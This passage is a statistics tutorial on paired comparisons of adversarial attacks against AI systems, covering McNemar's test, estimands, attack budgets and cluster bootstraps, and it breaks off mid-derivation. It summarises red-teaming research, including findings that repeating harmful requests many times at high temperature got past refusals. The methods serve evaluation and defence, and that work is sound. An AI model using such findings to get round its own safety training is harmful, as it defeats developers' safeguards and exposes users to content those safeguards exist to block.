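# Statistics for paired comparisons of adversarial attacks: cluster bootstraps, noninferiority margins and very small effects

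## What a paired attack comparison measures

In a paired comparison of adversarial attacks, researchers run two attacks against the same AI system on the same test items, then study the difference on each item. An adversarial attack is an input or series of inputs designed to make an AI system behave in a way its developer tried to prevent. For example, an attack might get a chatbot to give instructions it should refuse, or cause an image classifier to mislabel a picture after a change too small for people to notice. Developers and outside testers run attacks to learn how well a system resists them. They compare attacks because a new one may be stronger or use fewer resources than the one they rely on, and because a weak attack makes a system look safer than it is.

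Few researchers in this field check whether the differences they publish could be due to chance. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) lists three years of papers on jailbreaks, attacks that bypass a language model's safety training. Only about 5% of those papers include a statistical test that accounts for variation in success rates.

### What goes into a success rate

The smallest unit of an attack evaluation is the goal, a single test item such as a forbidden request or an image. A dataset is a collection of goals from one team or source. The attack sends an input to the target (the system under attack), the target responds, and a judge decides whether the attempt succeeded. The judge can be a person, a fixed rule or another model. The success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successes.

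Some studies instead use a graded harm score or a detection statistic such as AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Attack utility is the general name for whichever score a study uses, and it does not measure how useful the target is to its ordinary users.

Two success rates are hard to compare unless nearly everything else stays the same. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found unsafe responses to 11.08% of prompts without an attack and to 18.65% with one, a gap of 7.57 points across the models it tested. An earlier edition had a gap of 19.8 points, but the new edition warns against reading the drop as progress in safety because the models, prompts, attacks and judges all changed.

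Chance can never be held entirely constant between runs. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and many attacks search at random too. A new seed, the random starting value of a run, can turn a success into a failure. Even an exact repeat can change the result. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran an identical command twice on one language model, and 1.3% of 25,282 test items flipped between right and wrong. They attributed the flips to harmless rounding errors in the hardware and software.

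The budget is the effort that researchers allow an attack, measured as the number of attempts, the number of calls to the target, or the size of the change to an image. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) criticize most papers for reporting an attack at a single level of effort, typically the one that gives the highest success rate within the available resources. In the experiments of *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the order of two attacks, and changing the evaluation procedure moved one family of attacks from the top of a ranking to the bottom. Attacks also have internal settings, and *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that success rates vary too much across these settings to judge an attack by one configuration. A paired comparison therefore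 compares two configurations at one budget under one judge.

### Standard error, confidence interval and p-value

Suppose an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 goals. Another 150 goals of the same kind would have given 71 successes, or 80. The standard error is the typical distance between the computed rate and the rate the attack would have over all goals of that kind. For a success rate $p$ on $n$ independent goals it is

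$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which comes to 4.1 percentage points here. A 95% confidence interval runs about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, in this case from 42% to 58%. The 95% describes the method: if many teams repeated the study with fresh goals and each built an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two attacks were equally good, not the probability that they are equally good. Researchers usually call a difference significant when the p-value is below 5%, though Kübler and colleagues note that this threshold has no deeper meaning.

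The 75-out-of-150 case comes from Beyer and colleagues, who use it to show how much uncertainty a small dataset leaves. They report that common safety datasets typically hold only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. They list sets of 100, 200, 313, 400 and 520, along with a few larger ones, and note that researchers often use subsets of as few as 40 prompts to save computing. At a success rate near 40%, the interval for a single attack extends about 10 points to either side with 100 prompts and still more than 4 points with 500. Beyer and colleagues grant that a small dataset can be good enough, since 50 prompts will show that an attack breaks nearly everything. Small datasets become a problem when the success rates of two attacks differ by a point or less.

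### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Attack A is the established reference attack. Attack B is a variant that needs less computing of its own but makes the same number of calls to the target. Researchers try both on six datasets of 200 goals each, with five runs per goal and a separate seed for every run. That makes 1,200 goals and 6,000 runs per attack. A succeeds in 2,400 runs (40.0%) and B in 2,370 (39.5%).

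The data have one row per goal. Four rows might look like this, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

| Dataset | Goal | A, runs 1–5 | B, runs 1–5 | A's rate | B's rate | B − A (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 1 1 | 100% | 80% | −20 |
| 6 | 200 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 | 0% | 20% | +20 |

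The last column holds the paired difference: the new attack's score minus the reference attack's score on the same goal at the same budget. A negative value means that the new attack is weaker. Averages of that column within each dataset give:

| Dataset | Runs per attack | B's successes minus A's | B − A (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | −4 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 1,000 | −11 | −1.1 |
| 3 | 1,000 | +3 | +0.3 |
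| 4 | 1,000 | −8 | −0.8 |
| 5 | 1,000 | −2 | −0.2 |
| 6 | 1,000 | −8 | −0.8 |
| All | 6,000 | −30 | −0.5 |

Across the 1,200 goals, the paired differences have a standard deviation (the typical distance of single values from their mean) of only 5 points. With five runs per goal, a goal's rate moves in steps of 20 points, so A and B must have identical rates on the great majority of goals. For instance, B might succeed in one run fewer than A on 53 goals, one run more on 23, and the same number on the other 1,124. An attack and its cheaper variant could well have results this similar, but unrelated attacks would differ on far more goals.

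### Why pairing helps

Some goals succeed with almost any attack and others with none, so a sample with too many easy goals raises the measured success rates of both A and B. Taking the difference between their rates on the same goals removes this shared increase.

Let $A$ and $B$ be the two scores on a randomly chosen goal, with true means $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Variance is the expected squared distance from the mean (the square of the standard deviation), so

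$$\mathrm{Var}(B-A)=E\big[\big((B-\beta)-(A-\alpha)\big)^2\big].$$

Multiplying out the square gives three terms:

$$\mathrm{Var}(B-A)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)=E[(A-\alpha)(B-\beta)]$, is positive when goals that are easy for one attack tend to be easy for the other. An unpaired analysis adds the two variances as if the covariance were zero, which overstates the uncertainty when the covariance is positive.

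For language-model tests, current practice goes back to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, who regards the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. His paired standard error needs only the column of differences. With $d_i$ for the paired difference on goal $i$ and $\bar d$ for the mean difference,

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}.$$

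In the example, the standard error of the paired difference is $5/\sqrt{1200}$, or 0.14 points. The 95% interval for B − A runs from −0.78 to −0.22, with a p-value of about 0.0005. On the same data, the unpaired formula, $\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2}$, gives a standard error of 2.0 points and an interval from −4.4 to +3.4. It is this large because nearly every goal scores either 0% or 100%, so each attack's own rate has a standard error of 1.4 points. For the interval around a half-point difference to exclude zero, the unpaired analysis would need about 74,000 goals, compared with just under 400 for the paired analysis.

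Real comparisons seldom gain that much from pairing. The example implies a correlation of about 0.995 between the two attacks' scores. *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's work by his employer, Anthropic, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular tests. At 0.7, the example's standard error would be 1.1 points, too large to distinguish a half-point difference from noise. Two variants of one attack on one target may agree much more closely than different models answering the same questions, so an analyst should compute the correlation rather than assume it.

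Pairing also fails to remove the random variation between runs on the same goal. Miller splits each score into a part that belongs to the question (here, the goal) and a random part that belongs to the run. Only the question parts of the two scores are correlated, so only they cancel. Averaging $K$ runs per goal reduces the variance of the random part to $1/K$ of what it was. If the goals' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two runs cut the total variance of a success rate by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller warns against pooling all runs as if they were independent, because the five runs on a goal do not amount to five separate goals.

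Under his planning formula, a test needs 969 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time, assuming a correlation of 0.5 and no randomness between runs. The number grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a half-point difference takes 36 times as many questions, close to 35,000.

### Yes-or-no outcomes: only disagreements count

When each attack has a single run per goal, the whole comparison fits into a two-by-two table. The first runs of the invented example might give:

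| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 469 | 11 | 480 |
| A fails | 5 | 715 | 720 |
| Total | 474 | 726 | 1,200 |

Call the number of goals on which only A succeeds $b$ (here 11) and the number on which only B succeeds $c$ (here 5). These 16 are the discordant goals. The difference in success rates is $(c-b)/n$, since the 469 shared successes cancel. The uncertainty depends on the same cells. Write $p_b$ and $p_c$ for the probabilities of the two kinds of disagreement. A yes-or-no score with success rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, and the covariance is the probability that both attacks succeed minus the product of their success rates. With these put into the identity above, the probability of a shared success drops out:

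$$\mathrm{Var}(B-A)=p_b+p_c-(p_b-p_c)^2.$$

The statistician Quinn McNemar built a test on this in 1947. If the attacks are equally good, each discordant goal is a fair coin toss between A and B, and

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, a standard reference curve. Here it is $36/16=2.25$, with a p-value of 0.13. One run per goal is too little to separate A from B. The paired standard error is 0.33 points, against 0.14 for the average of five runs.

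The other 1,184 goals do not affect the test. Kübler and colleagues prove that, in a comparison of two language models, deleting every item on which the models agree leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. But agreement does affect the size of the difference in points. Adding 1,000 goals that neither attack can break leaves $\chi^2$ at 2.25 but shrinks the gap from 0.50 to 0.27 points. Readers therefore need to know which goals were included to judge how large a difference is.

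They also calculate that under ordinary conditions, with accuracy near 50% and disagreement on 10% of items, ignoring the pairing makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large. Using the paired test on 25,282 items, they could attribute a drop of 0.79 points to real degradation, with a p-value of about 0.00002.

McNemar's test has several versions, which can give different results when there are few discordant goals but nearly coincide when there are hundreds. The exact version computes the coin-toss probabilities directly and gives a p-value of 0.21 for the table above. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value and gives 0.14. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. The ordinary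 version's false-alarm rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios but was never higher than 5.37%. The mid-p version's rate never exceeded 5%, and its power was almost the same. The paper advises against the exact and "continuity-corrected" versions because they were too conservative. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) still uses the continuity correction, and Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided exact test.

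When researchers publish only totals, readers can't run a paired test. Beyer and colleagues, for example, asked whether OpenAI's o1 handles harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts better than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By their reading of a published chart, o1 answered 232 of 250 prompts correctly and Sonnet 222. An unpaired test gave a p-value of about 0.12, and they concluded that the public data could not settle the question. But both models had faced the same 250 prompts, and the result of a paired test depends on how many were discordant, meaning that only one model answered correctly. The chart doesn't show that number. The totals allow anything from 10 to 46 discordant prompts, which puts McNemar's p-value between 0.002 and 0.14. The difference would be significant with 26 or fewer.

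### Three questions about half a point

The half-point deficit of attack B raises three questions, and each needs its own method.

The confidence interval for the difference, −0.78 to −0.22, excludes zero, which indicates that B is weaker. Any difference whose confidence interval excludes zero is called a resolved difference, whatever its size. But this interval was calculated as if the 1,200 goals were independent draws from one population. The goals came in six batches, and B was ahead in one of them. An analyst who wants to draw conclusions about future datasets may have to treat the batches, rather than the goals, as the independent units.

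A team that wants to save computing by using attack B instead of attack A needs assurance that B is worse by at most some tolerable amount, not that B is better. A test of "no difference" cannot give that assurance, because it can lead the team to reject B over a trivial loss if the study is large and can miss a serious loss if the study is small.

B succeeds five fewer times than A per 1,000 runs. Whether that difference is acceptable for an attack that uses fewer resources depends on the purpose of the evaluation and can't be determined from a p-value.

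## What the interval should cover: these tests, new goals or new datasets

The interval of −0.78 to −0.22 points for B − A describes how far the result might move if other researchers repeated the study. How far it moves depends on whether they rerun the same 1,200 goals with new seeds, collect new goals from the same six sources, or use new datasets. Each kind of repetition has a different estimand (the quantity being estimated), and the same results can have a different standard error for each.

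Many papers don't specify their estimand. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparisons of success rates often fail to support the conclusions researchers draw from them. Suppose one attack succeeds on 65% of goals and another on 40%. These rates describe attempts already made. An analyst who calls the first attack superior is making an inference about attempts that nobody has made yet, and has to specify which attempts those are.

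### The benchmark as the whole target

Some analysts want to draw conclusions only about the benchmark's fixed set of test items, so they treat only the runs as varying. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts this view for a driving theory test with published questions, and for important open problems, where the goal is to solve those particular problems. A developer who runs the same list of attacks before every release is in a similar position.

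This view has the advantage that an interval covering only reruns depends on the seeds, which are random. It doesn't require treating the goals as a random sample from a larger population, which they almost never are. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 language models on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. They selected the problems by date and acknowledge that treating them as a random sample from a larger population is an idealization. Teams that write or collect harmful prompts don't draw them at random either.

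### Goals as a sample

Most readers of an attack comparison care about goals other than the ones tested, so Miller treats test questions as draws from an unseen population. Wang agrees with this approach for most tests. In Wang's example, two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other 52, and neither ever changes an answer. Rerunning the test would give the same scores, so an interval that covers only reruns would have zero width. But if a model has an even chance of answering a new question correctly, its score will typically vary by about five from one set of 100 questions to the next, so a lead of two is very weak evidence that one model is better.

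*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, gives the two targets separate names. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the included questions and generalized accuracy as performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because only the interval for generalized accuracy includes the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

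For a single model's score, the formulas in Zhou and colleagues show how far apart the two answers can be. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the model passes problem $i$, with $N$ problems and $R$ runs of each. Write $\mu_w$ for the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, which measures the randomness within a problem, and $\sigma_b^2$ for the variance of $p_i$ between problems. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{same problems}}=\frac{\mu_w}{NR},\qquad \mathrm{Var}_{\text{new problems}}=\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\mu_w}{R}\right).$$

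Pooling all the runs, which Miller warns against, estimates the variance as $(\sigma_b^2+\mu_w)/(NR)$. This is too large for the same problems, because differences in difficulty don't change from run to run, but too small for new problems, because it divides the variance in difficulty by the total number of runs instead of the number of problems. In their data, the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should be for the same problems and about half as wide for new ones.

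Neither formula corrects for goals that misrepresent the population. Chouldechova and colleagues read 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had written as violations of AI companies' usage policies. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged one to be a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly permitted. Standard errors don't reflect this kind of mismatch, because new draws from the same flawed source would repeat it.

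### Prediction noise and data noise

Wang names the two parts into which Miller splits a score: prediction noise between runs and data noise between questions. For the score $A(x,\varepsilon)$ on question $x$ with seed $\varepsilon$, the total variance splits exactly in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\varepsilon}[A]=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big(E_\varepsilon[A]\big)}_{\text{data}}+\underbrace{E_x\big(\mathrm{Var}_\varepsilon[A]\big)}_{\text{prediction}}.$$

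The data term is the variance across questions of each question's average over all possible seeds. The prediction term is the variance between seeds on each question, averaged over the questions. The identity also holds for the paired difference B − A. Its data term is usually much smaller, since it reflects only how much B's advantage or disadvantage changes from goal to goal.

HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, gives an idea of the gains. For typical pairs of models that solve about half the tasks, Wang reports:

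| Analysis | Standard error of the difference (points) | Difference needed for p < 0.05 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 4 | 8 |
| Paired | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 1–2 | 2–4 |

The last column is about 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, about half of all studies would fail to detect it, so anyone planning a study needs to use a larger multiple.

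Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that prediction noise typically exceeds data noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data was typically less than half the standard error from predictions. For two coding models trained from the same starting point, it was about a sixth of the standard error from predictions, so averaging 36 runs would cut the standard error of the difference to roughly a quarter. Variants of one attack may well resemble each other this closely. But Wang's data all come from tests of whether models answer correctly, not from attacks, and the analysis does not correct for related questions.

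Zhou and colleagues seem to find the opposite. For their median model, even unlimited reruns would narrow the interval by only 14%. But they measured single scores, where the full variation in difficulty remains, and for about 80% of the problems their models either passed all five runs or failed all five. They also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks its words, low, at 0.3. On one programming test, Wang found that data noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total hardly changed. Lowering the temperature is therefore a poor way to get steadier results. In an example of Miller's, it makes even a slightly more likely answer certain and triples the variance that averaging over reruns cannot remove.

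Averaging over $K$ seeds therefore reduces only the prediction noise. The invented comparison of A and B is an extreme case. Suppose that on every goal A succeeds in either all five runs or none, so that its 2,400 successes come from 480 goals. B fails one run in five on 53 of those goals and succeeds in one run of five on 23 others. Only these 76 goals show any variation between runs. For each of them, the estimated variance of the five-run average is

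$$\frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{5}{4}\cdot 0.8\cdot 0.2=0.04,$$

or 400 squared percentage points, where the factor 5/4 corrects for estimating a variance from only five runs. The standard error for reruns of the same goals is then $\sqrt{76\times 400}/1200$, or 0.145 points. The spread of the paired differences gave $5/\sqrt{1200}=0.144$. So prediction noise is enough to explain all the visible variation between goals, and the interval is −0.78 to −0.22 whether the next study uses the same goals or new ones from the same six datasets. If the data noise really is close to zero, 50 runs per goal would reduce the standard error to about 0.05.

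Prediction noise is best estimated within each goal, as here. Some researchers instead compute five overall success rates, one per run, and take their standard deviation. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the variance estimate from that method had about 500 times the variance of the within-goal estimate across simulated studies. The within-goal method assumes that every goal gets an independent seed. If an attack trains a component once and then uses it on every goal, an unlucky training seed lowers all the results together, and the within-goal estimate does not include that variation.

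### Datasets as a sample

Most people who study a comparison of attacks want to know whether B can replace A on their own lists of prompts, which other people wrote about other topics. For that purpose, the six datasets are a sample, just as the goals are. Goals from one source share authors, subjects and wording, so 200 of them are less informative about other sources than 200 goals from 200 sources would be. Miller makes a similar adjustment for related questions. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, treating passages as the independent units raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

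*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026), a comparison of search models, uses a regression with a random shift for each dataset and reports estimates averaged over those shifts. In a paired comparison of attacks, a shift that affects both attacks equally cancels out of B − A, so the regression must also let the difference between the attacks vary by dataset.

In the invented example, the six dataset differences range from −1.1 to +0.3 points. If we treat these as six observations, their standard deviation is 0.506 and the standard error of their mean is $0.506/\sqrt{6}=0.207$, about 1.4 times the standard error of 0.144 for fixed datasets.

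The increase comes from B's deficit being larger in some datasets than in others. If the true deficit were the same everywhere, the six values would still differ, because each is an average over only 200 goals, but their standard deviation would be around $5/\sqrt{200}=0.35$ points. The excess suggests that the true difference varies between datasets with a variance $\tau^2$ of about $0.506^2-0.354^2=0.13$. For $M$ datasets of equal size with $N$ goals in total,

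$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{\tau^2}{M}+\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_D^2+\frac{\sigma_P^2}{K}\right),$$

where $\sigma_D^2$ is the data variance within datasets and $\sigma_P^2$ the prediction variance of a single run. An interval for reruns needs only $\sigma_P^2/(KN)$. An interval for new goals needs both variances in the parentheses, and an interval for new datasets needs the whole formula.

Although $\tau^2$ is only 0.13 and the variance between goals is 25, the formula divides the first by 6 and the second by 1,200, so the two parts are nearly equal, at 0.022 and 0.021. Adding seeds until each goal has fifty runs would reduce the standard error to about 0.05 for fixed datasets, but only to about 0.15 for new ones. Adding goals from the same six sources would have the same limit, which only more datasets would lower.

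Both standard errors are correct. The 0.144 is for B's true average difference over these six datasets, and the 0.207 is for the average over all the datasets that the six are supposed to represent. An interval based on 0.207 needs a multiplier larger than 1.96 because there are only six datasets.

The six datasets are not a random sample. Researchers use the collections that exist and that reviewers recognize, so it is hard to say what population they represent. Six values are also too few to estimate $\tau^2$ precisely. Even if B's deficit were the same on every dataset, a spread this large would occur about 7% of the time. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) has the same problem with six language models. It describes its estimates of the variance between models as indicative rather than precise, and limits its main conclusions to those six.

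That policy is reasonable if the paper limits its conclusion to the datasets tested, as in "B is weaker than A on these six datasets", which can be reported with the standard error of 0.144. The unqualified conclusion "B is weaker than A" is also a claim about other datasets, so it needs the larger standard error even though the six datasets are not a random sample.

### Why the budget is not a source of noise

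An analyst can treat seeds, goals and datasets as random draws, but a budget is a setting that someone chooses. An attack's success rates with five attempts and with 100 are different quantities, not noisy measurements of the same one. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, makes this distinction for evaluations in general. Variation from items, prompt wordings and reruns shrinks as researchers average over more of them. The effect of a fixed setting, such as the temperature or the scoring method, does not, so Messing recommends showing how the result changes with it. An analyst who treated budgets as random draws would count results at six, seven and eight attempts as new evidence, although they come from nearly the same responses.

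Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing attacks with different budgets to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. They found such a comparison in a paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an established one. The established attack got one response per goal, while the new one got 392, from which an automatic scorer picked the best. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is $1-0.99^{392}$, or 98%.

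Best-of-many rates can also change when the one-shot rate stays the same. Suppose the one-shot rate is 20%. With 49 attempts, the rate is still 20% if a fifth of the goals always succeed and the rest never do, but it rises to almost 100% if every goal has a 20% chance on each attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a smaller effect of this kind when they varied the target's settings. One-shot success stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while best-of-49 success rose with the temperature. They also found that repeating harmful requests 50 times at a high temperature, without any attack, succeeded on 83% of them. In the study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 attacks reached 88% on the same target with about 50 attempts, though under a different judge.

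Chouldechova and colleagues recommend writing down a threat model so that two rates can be compared. It has three parts: the criteria for success (which the judge only approximates), the distribution of goals, and the conditions, such as the attacker's resources and information. Both rates must also use the same rule for combining several attempts into one verdict.

That rule alone can reverse the invented comparison. If a goal counts as broken when any of its five runs succeeds, A breaks 480 goals. B breaks the same 480, since it fails at most one run on each, plus the 23 on which it succeeds once. B goes from half a point behind to 1.9 points ahead, and all 23 discordant goals favor B. Adding seeds makes the average a more precise estimate of the success rate for one attempt, but it changes what the best-of-seeds figure estimates, because the best of five seeds estimates the success rate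 for five attempts.

### One budget, the whole curve or the area under it

Equal budgets require a common unit. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, count calls to the target, because every attack on a system with hidden internals has to make them, companies restrict them, and anyone can count them. The computing power a commercial target uses is generally not public. The paper separately counts calls to any model that helps the attacker.

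Let $s_i(b)$ be 1 if the attack succeeds on goal $i$ within $b$ calls and 0 otherwise. The success rate at budget $b$ is

$$S(b)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(b),$$

and a plot of $S(b)$ for every $b$ is the success-against-budget curve. It can never fall, but two curves can cross. On one target with 200 goals, He and colleagues found that one attack led another by 60.5% to 43.5% at five calls and trailed it by 91.5% to 96.0% at 100. These rates are enough for a rough check with McNemar's test. At five calls the p-value is at most 0.014, however the two sets of broken goals overlap. At 100 calls it could be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.07, depending on the number of discordant goals. The early lead is therefore well supported, and the later one less so.

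The result at a single budget is the right summary for a team that knows how many calls it can make. Each goal then has one paired difference, and the paired standard error applies as before. But an author who has already seen two crossing curves can pick the budget at which the preferred attack wins.

Reporting a full curve removes that freedom. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) argues for full curves in tests of image classifiers, where the budget is the size of the change to the image. Its evidence is about defenses rather than attacks. Varying the permitted size on one standard image set moved 17 defenses at least five places in the ranking. But a curve gives no single verdict, and its points all come from the same goals, so a hundred budgets don't provide a hundred independent results. A separate 95% interval at each budget also doesn't give 95% confidence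 in the curve as a whole.

The area under a curve condenses it into one number. Cinà, Rony and colleagues, in *AttackBench*, tested 102 implementations of image attacks with the same cap on queries. They plotted the classifier's remaining accuracy against the size of the change, so a smaller area means a stronger attack. Raw areas are not comparable between classifiers, which start from different accuracies on unchanged images. Let $\rho$ be that starting accuracy, $\varepsilon_0$ the smallest change at which the best attack on each image leaves no correct answers, $U_a$ the area for attack $a$, and $U_*$ the area for the best attack on each image. The normalized score is

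$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-U_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-U_*}.$$

The score equals 1 if the attack matches the best result on every image and 0 if it achieves nothing up to $\varepsilon_0$. Since $U_*$ depends on which attacks are in the pool, adding a strong attack can change the scores of all the others.

With calls as the budget, the area has a simpler meaning. He and colleagues report the average number of calls per goal, counting up to the first success, or up to the cap $B$ if there is none. An attack makes call $b+1$ only on goals that it has not broken within $b$ calls, so

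$$\text{average calls}=\sum_{b=0}^{B-1}\big(1-S(b)\big),\qquad S(0)=0,$$

which is the area above the success curve. For the two attacks whose curves crossed, the averages with a cap of 100 were 16.2 and 27.4 calls. By area the early leader is clearly better, although it has the lower success rate at 100 calls. The number of calls on each goal can also go into a paired difference with its own standard error.

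The area under the curve weights every budget up to the cap equally, but few evaluators care as much about late calls as early ones. A team that wants to replace A with B should therefore decide before the runs begin which budget it will use, test the difference at that budget, and publish the curve for readers with other budgets.

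## The cluster bootstrap, step by step

Once a team has fixed a budget and decided whether it cares about new runs, new goals or new datasets, it needs an interval for B − A. Standard-error formulas are enough for a plain average, but they are harder to derive for an area under a curve, a ratio of two rates or a best-of-five success rate. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, replaces the derivation with simulation. It draws new samples from the existing data and recomputes the statistic for each one. The spread of these values estimates how much the statistic would vary if someone repeated the study. A cluster bootstrap draws whole clusters (groups of results that share a source), so correlated results stay together.

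### The algorithm

For the invented comparison of A and B, an analyst who wants to draw conclusions about new datasets would proceed as follows:

1. Choose the top-level unit, meaning the largest group that counts as a random draw. Here it is the dataset, so there are six units.
2. Draw six datasets at random with replacement. Some will usually appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Take along everything that belongs to each drawn dataset: its 200 goals, the results of both attacks, all seeds and all budgets. A dataset that comes up twice counts twice.
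4. Recompute B − A from the new sample exactly as in the original analysis.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, typically 10,000.
6. Sort the results. The values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% are the ends of a 95% interval.

One draw might consist of datasets 1, 2, 2, 4, 5 and 6, whose differences average −0.73 points. Six datasets allow only $6^6=46{,}656$ possible draws, so a computer can go through all of them instead of sampling. The averages from these draws have a standard deviation of 0.189 points, and the middle 95% of them run from −0.85 to −0.12.

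With more units, the computer has to draw resamples at random, which adds a small error. At 10,000 draws, each end of the interval is typically off by about 3% of a standard error, and at 200 draws by about 19%. More draws reduce this error but add no information about the attacks.

Step 4 needs some care when datasets differ in size, because the number of goals then changes from draw to draw. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Guyonvarch, 2018) distinguishes an average that weights every individual equally from one that weights every group equally. An average over all goals depends mostly on the largest datasets, while an average over datasets gives a dataset of 40 prompts as much weight as one of 500. Either can be the right estimand, but every draw must use the same one and recompute its denominator.

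### Choosing the unit

The choice in step 1 can matter more than all the later steps. *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar et al., 2026) tested five language models as defenders against rental scams, using 300 scripted conversations from 20 scenario families. Each family contributes 15 conversations: a legitimate version and four kinds of fraud, each in three wordings. Conversations in a family share a property, an organization and an application process, so the researchers resampled the 20 families, kept all 15 conversations of each, and compared the models on the same resampled families.

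Llama 3.1 8B intervened in 24.2% of the 240 scam conversations, with an interval from 13.3% to 37.1%. The formula for 240 independent conversations would give 18.8% to 29.6%, less than half as wide. But clustering doesn't always widen an interval. GPT-4.1-mini intervened in 50.0%, and its interval of 44.6% to 55.4% is slightly narrower than the formula's 43.7% to 56.3%. This is probably because every family contains the same mix of frauds, so a model that responds mainly to the kind of fraud will have nearly the same rate in every family. These intervals apply to new families built to the same plan, not to rental scams in general.

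*Rethinking Fraud Safety Evaluation* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) resamples a smaller unit. It tests whether a language model refuses fraudsters earlier when it also gets a summary of the links between senders, organizations and requests. Its main comparisons use 80 paired differences, from two models, two seeds and 20 test cases per seed, and its bootstrap redraws the 80 as if they were independent. The seed decides which cases are used for training and testing. Both models faced the same test cases, so the 80 differences come from at most 40 distinct cases.

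Under a replayed attack, one version of the summary raised the early-refusal score (on a scale from 0 to 1) by 0.131, with an interval from 0.066 to 0.206. This interval could be too narrow because cases are repeated across the two models. If the two models' differences on a case had a correlation of $\rho$, the correct standard error would be larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+\rho}$, which is at most 1.41. Even with a factor of 1.41, the interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.24 and exclude zero.

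No such correction can repair a further dependence, which arises because all 20 test cases under a seed share a component that Jiang and colleagues trained on that seed's training cases. Two seeds are too few to show much about how results vary from one trained component to another. In a larger test of one model, with 160 cases under each seed, the gains were 0.116 and 0.109. That agreement is better evidence for the gain than the narrow interval from the 80 pairs.

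### Both attacks share every draw

The program should draw rows of the data table, with both attacks' results in each row, so that each resample uses the same goals for A and B. Drawing goals separately for each attack would remove the covariance between their scores, and with it the benefit of pairing. In the invented example with goals as the units, shared draws reproduce the paired standard error of 0.144 points, while separate draws reproduce the unpaired one of 2.0 points.

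The same rule applies to budgets, so each draw should recompute the whole curve of success against budget from one set of goals. These curves can also be used to compute a simultaneous band, which is meant to contain the entire true curve in 95% of repeated studies.

Let $D(b)$ be the observed difference B − A at budget $b$, $D^*(b)$ its value in one draw, and $\mathrm{SE}(b)$ the standard deviation of $D^*(b)$ over all draws. For each draw, the analyst finds the largest standardized deviation anywhere on the curve:

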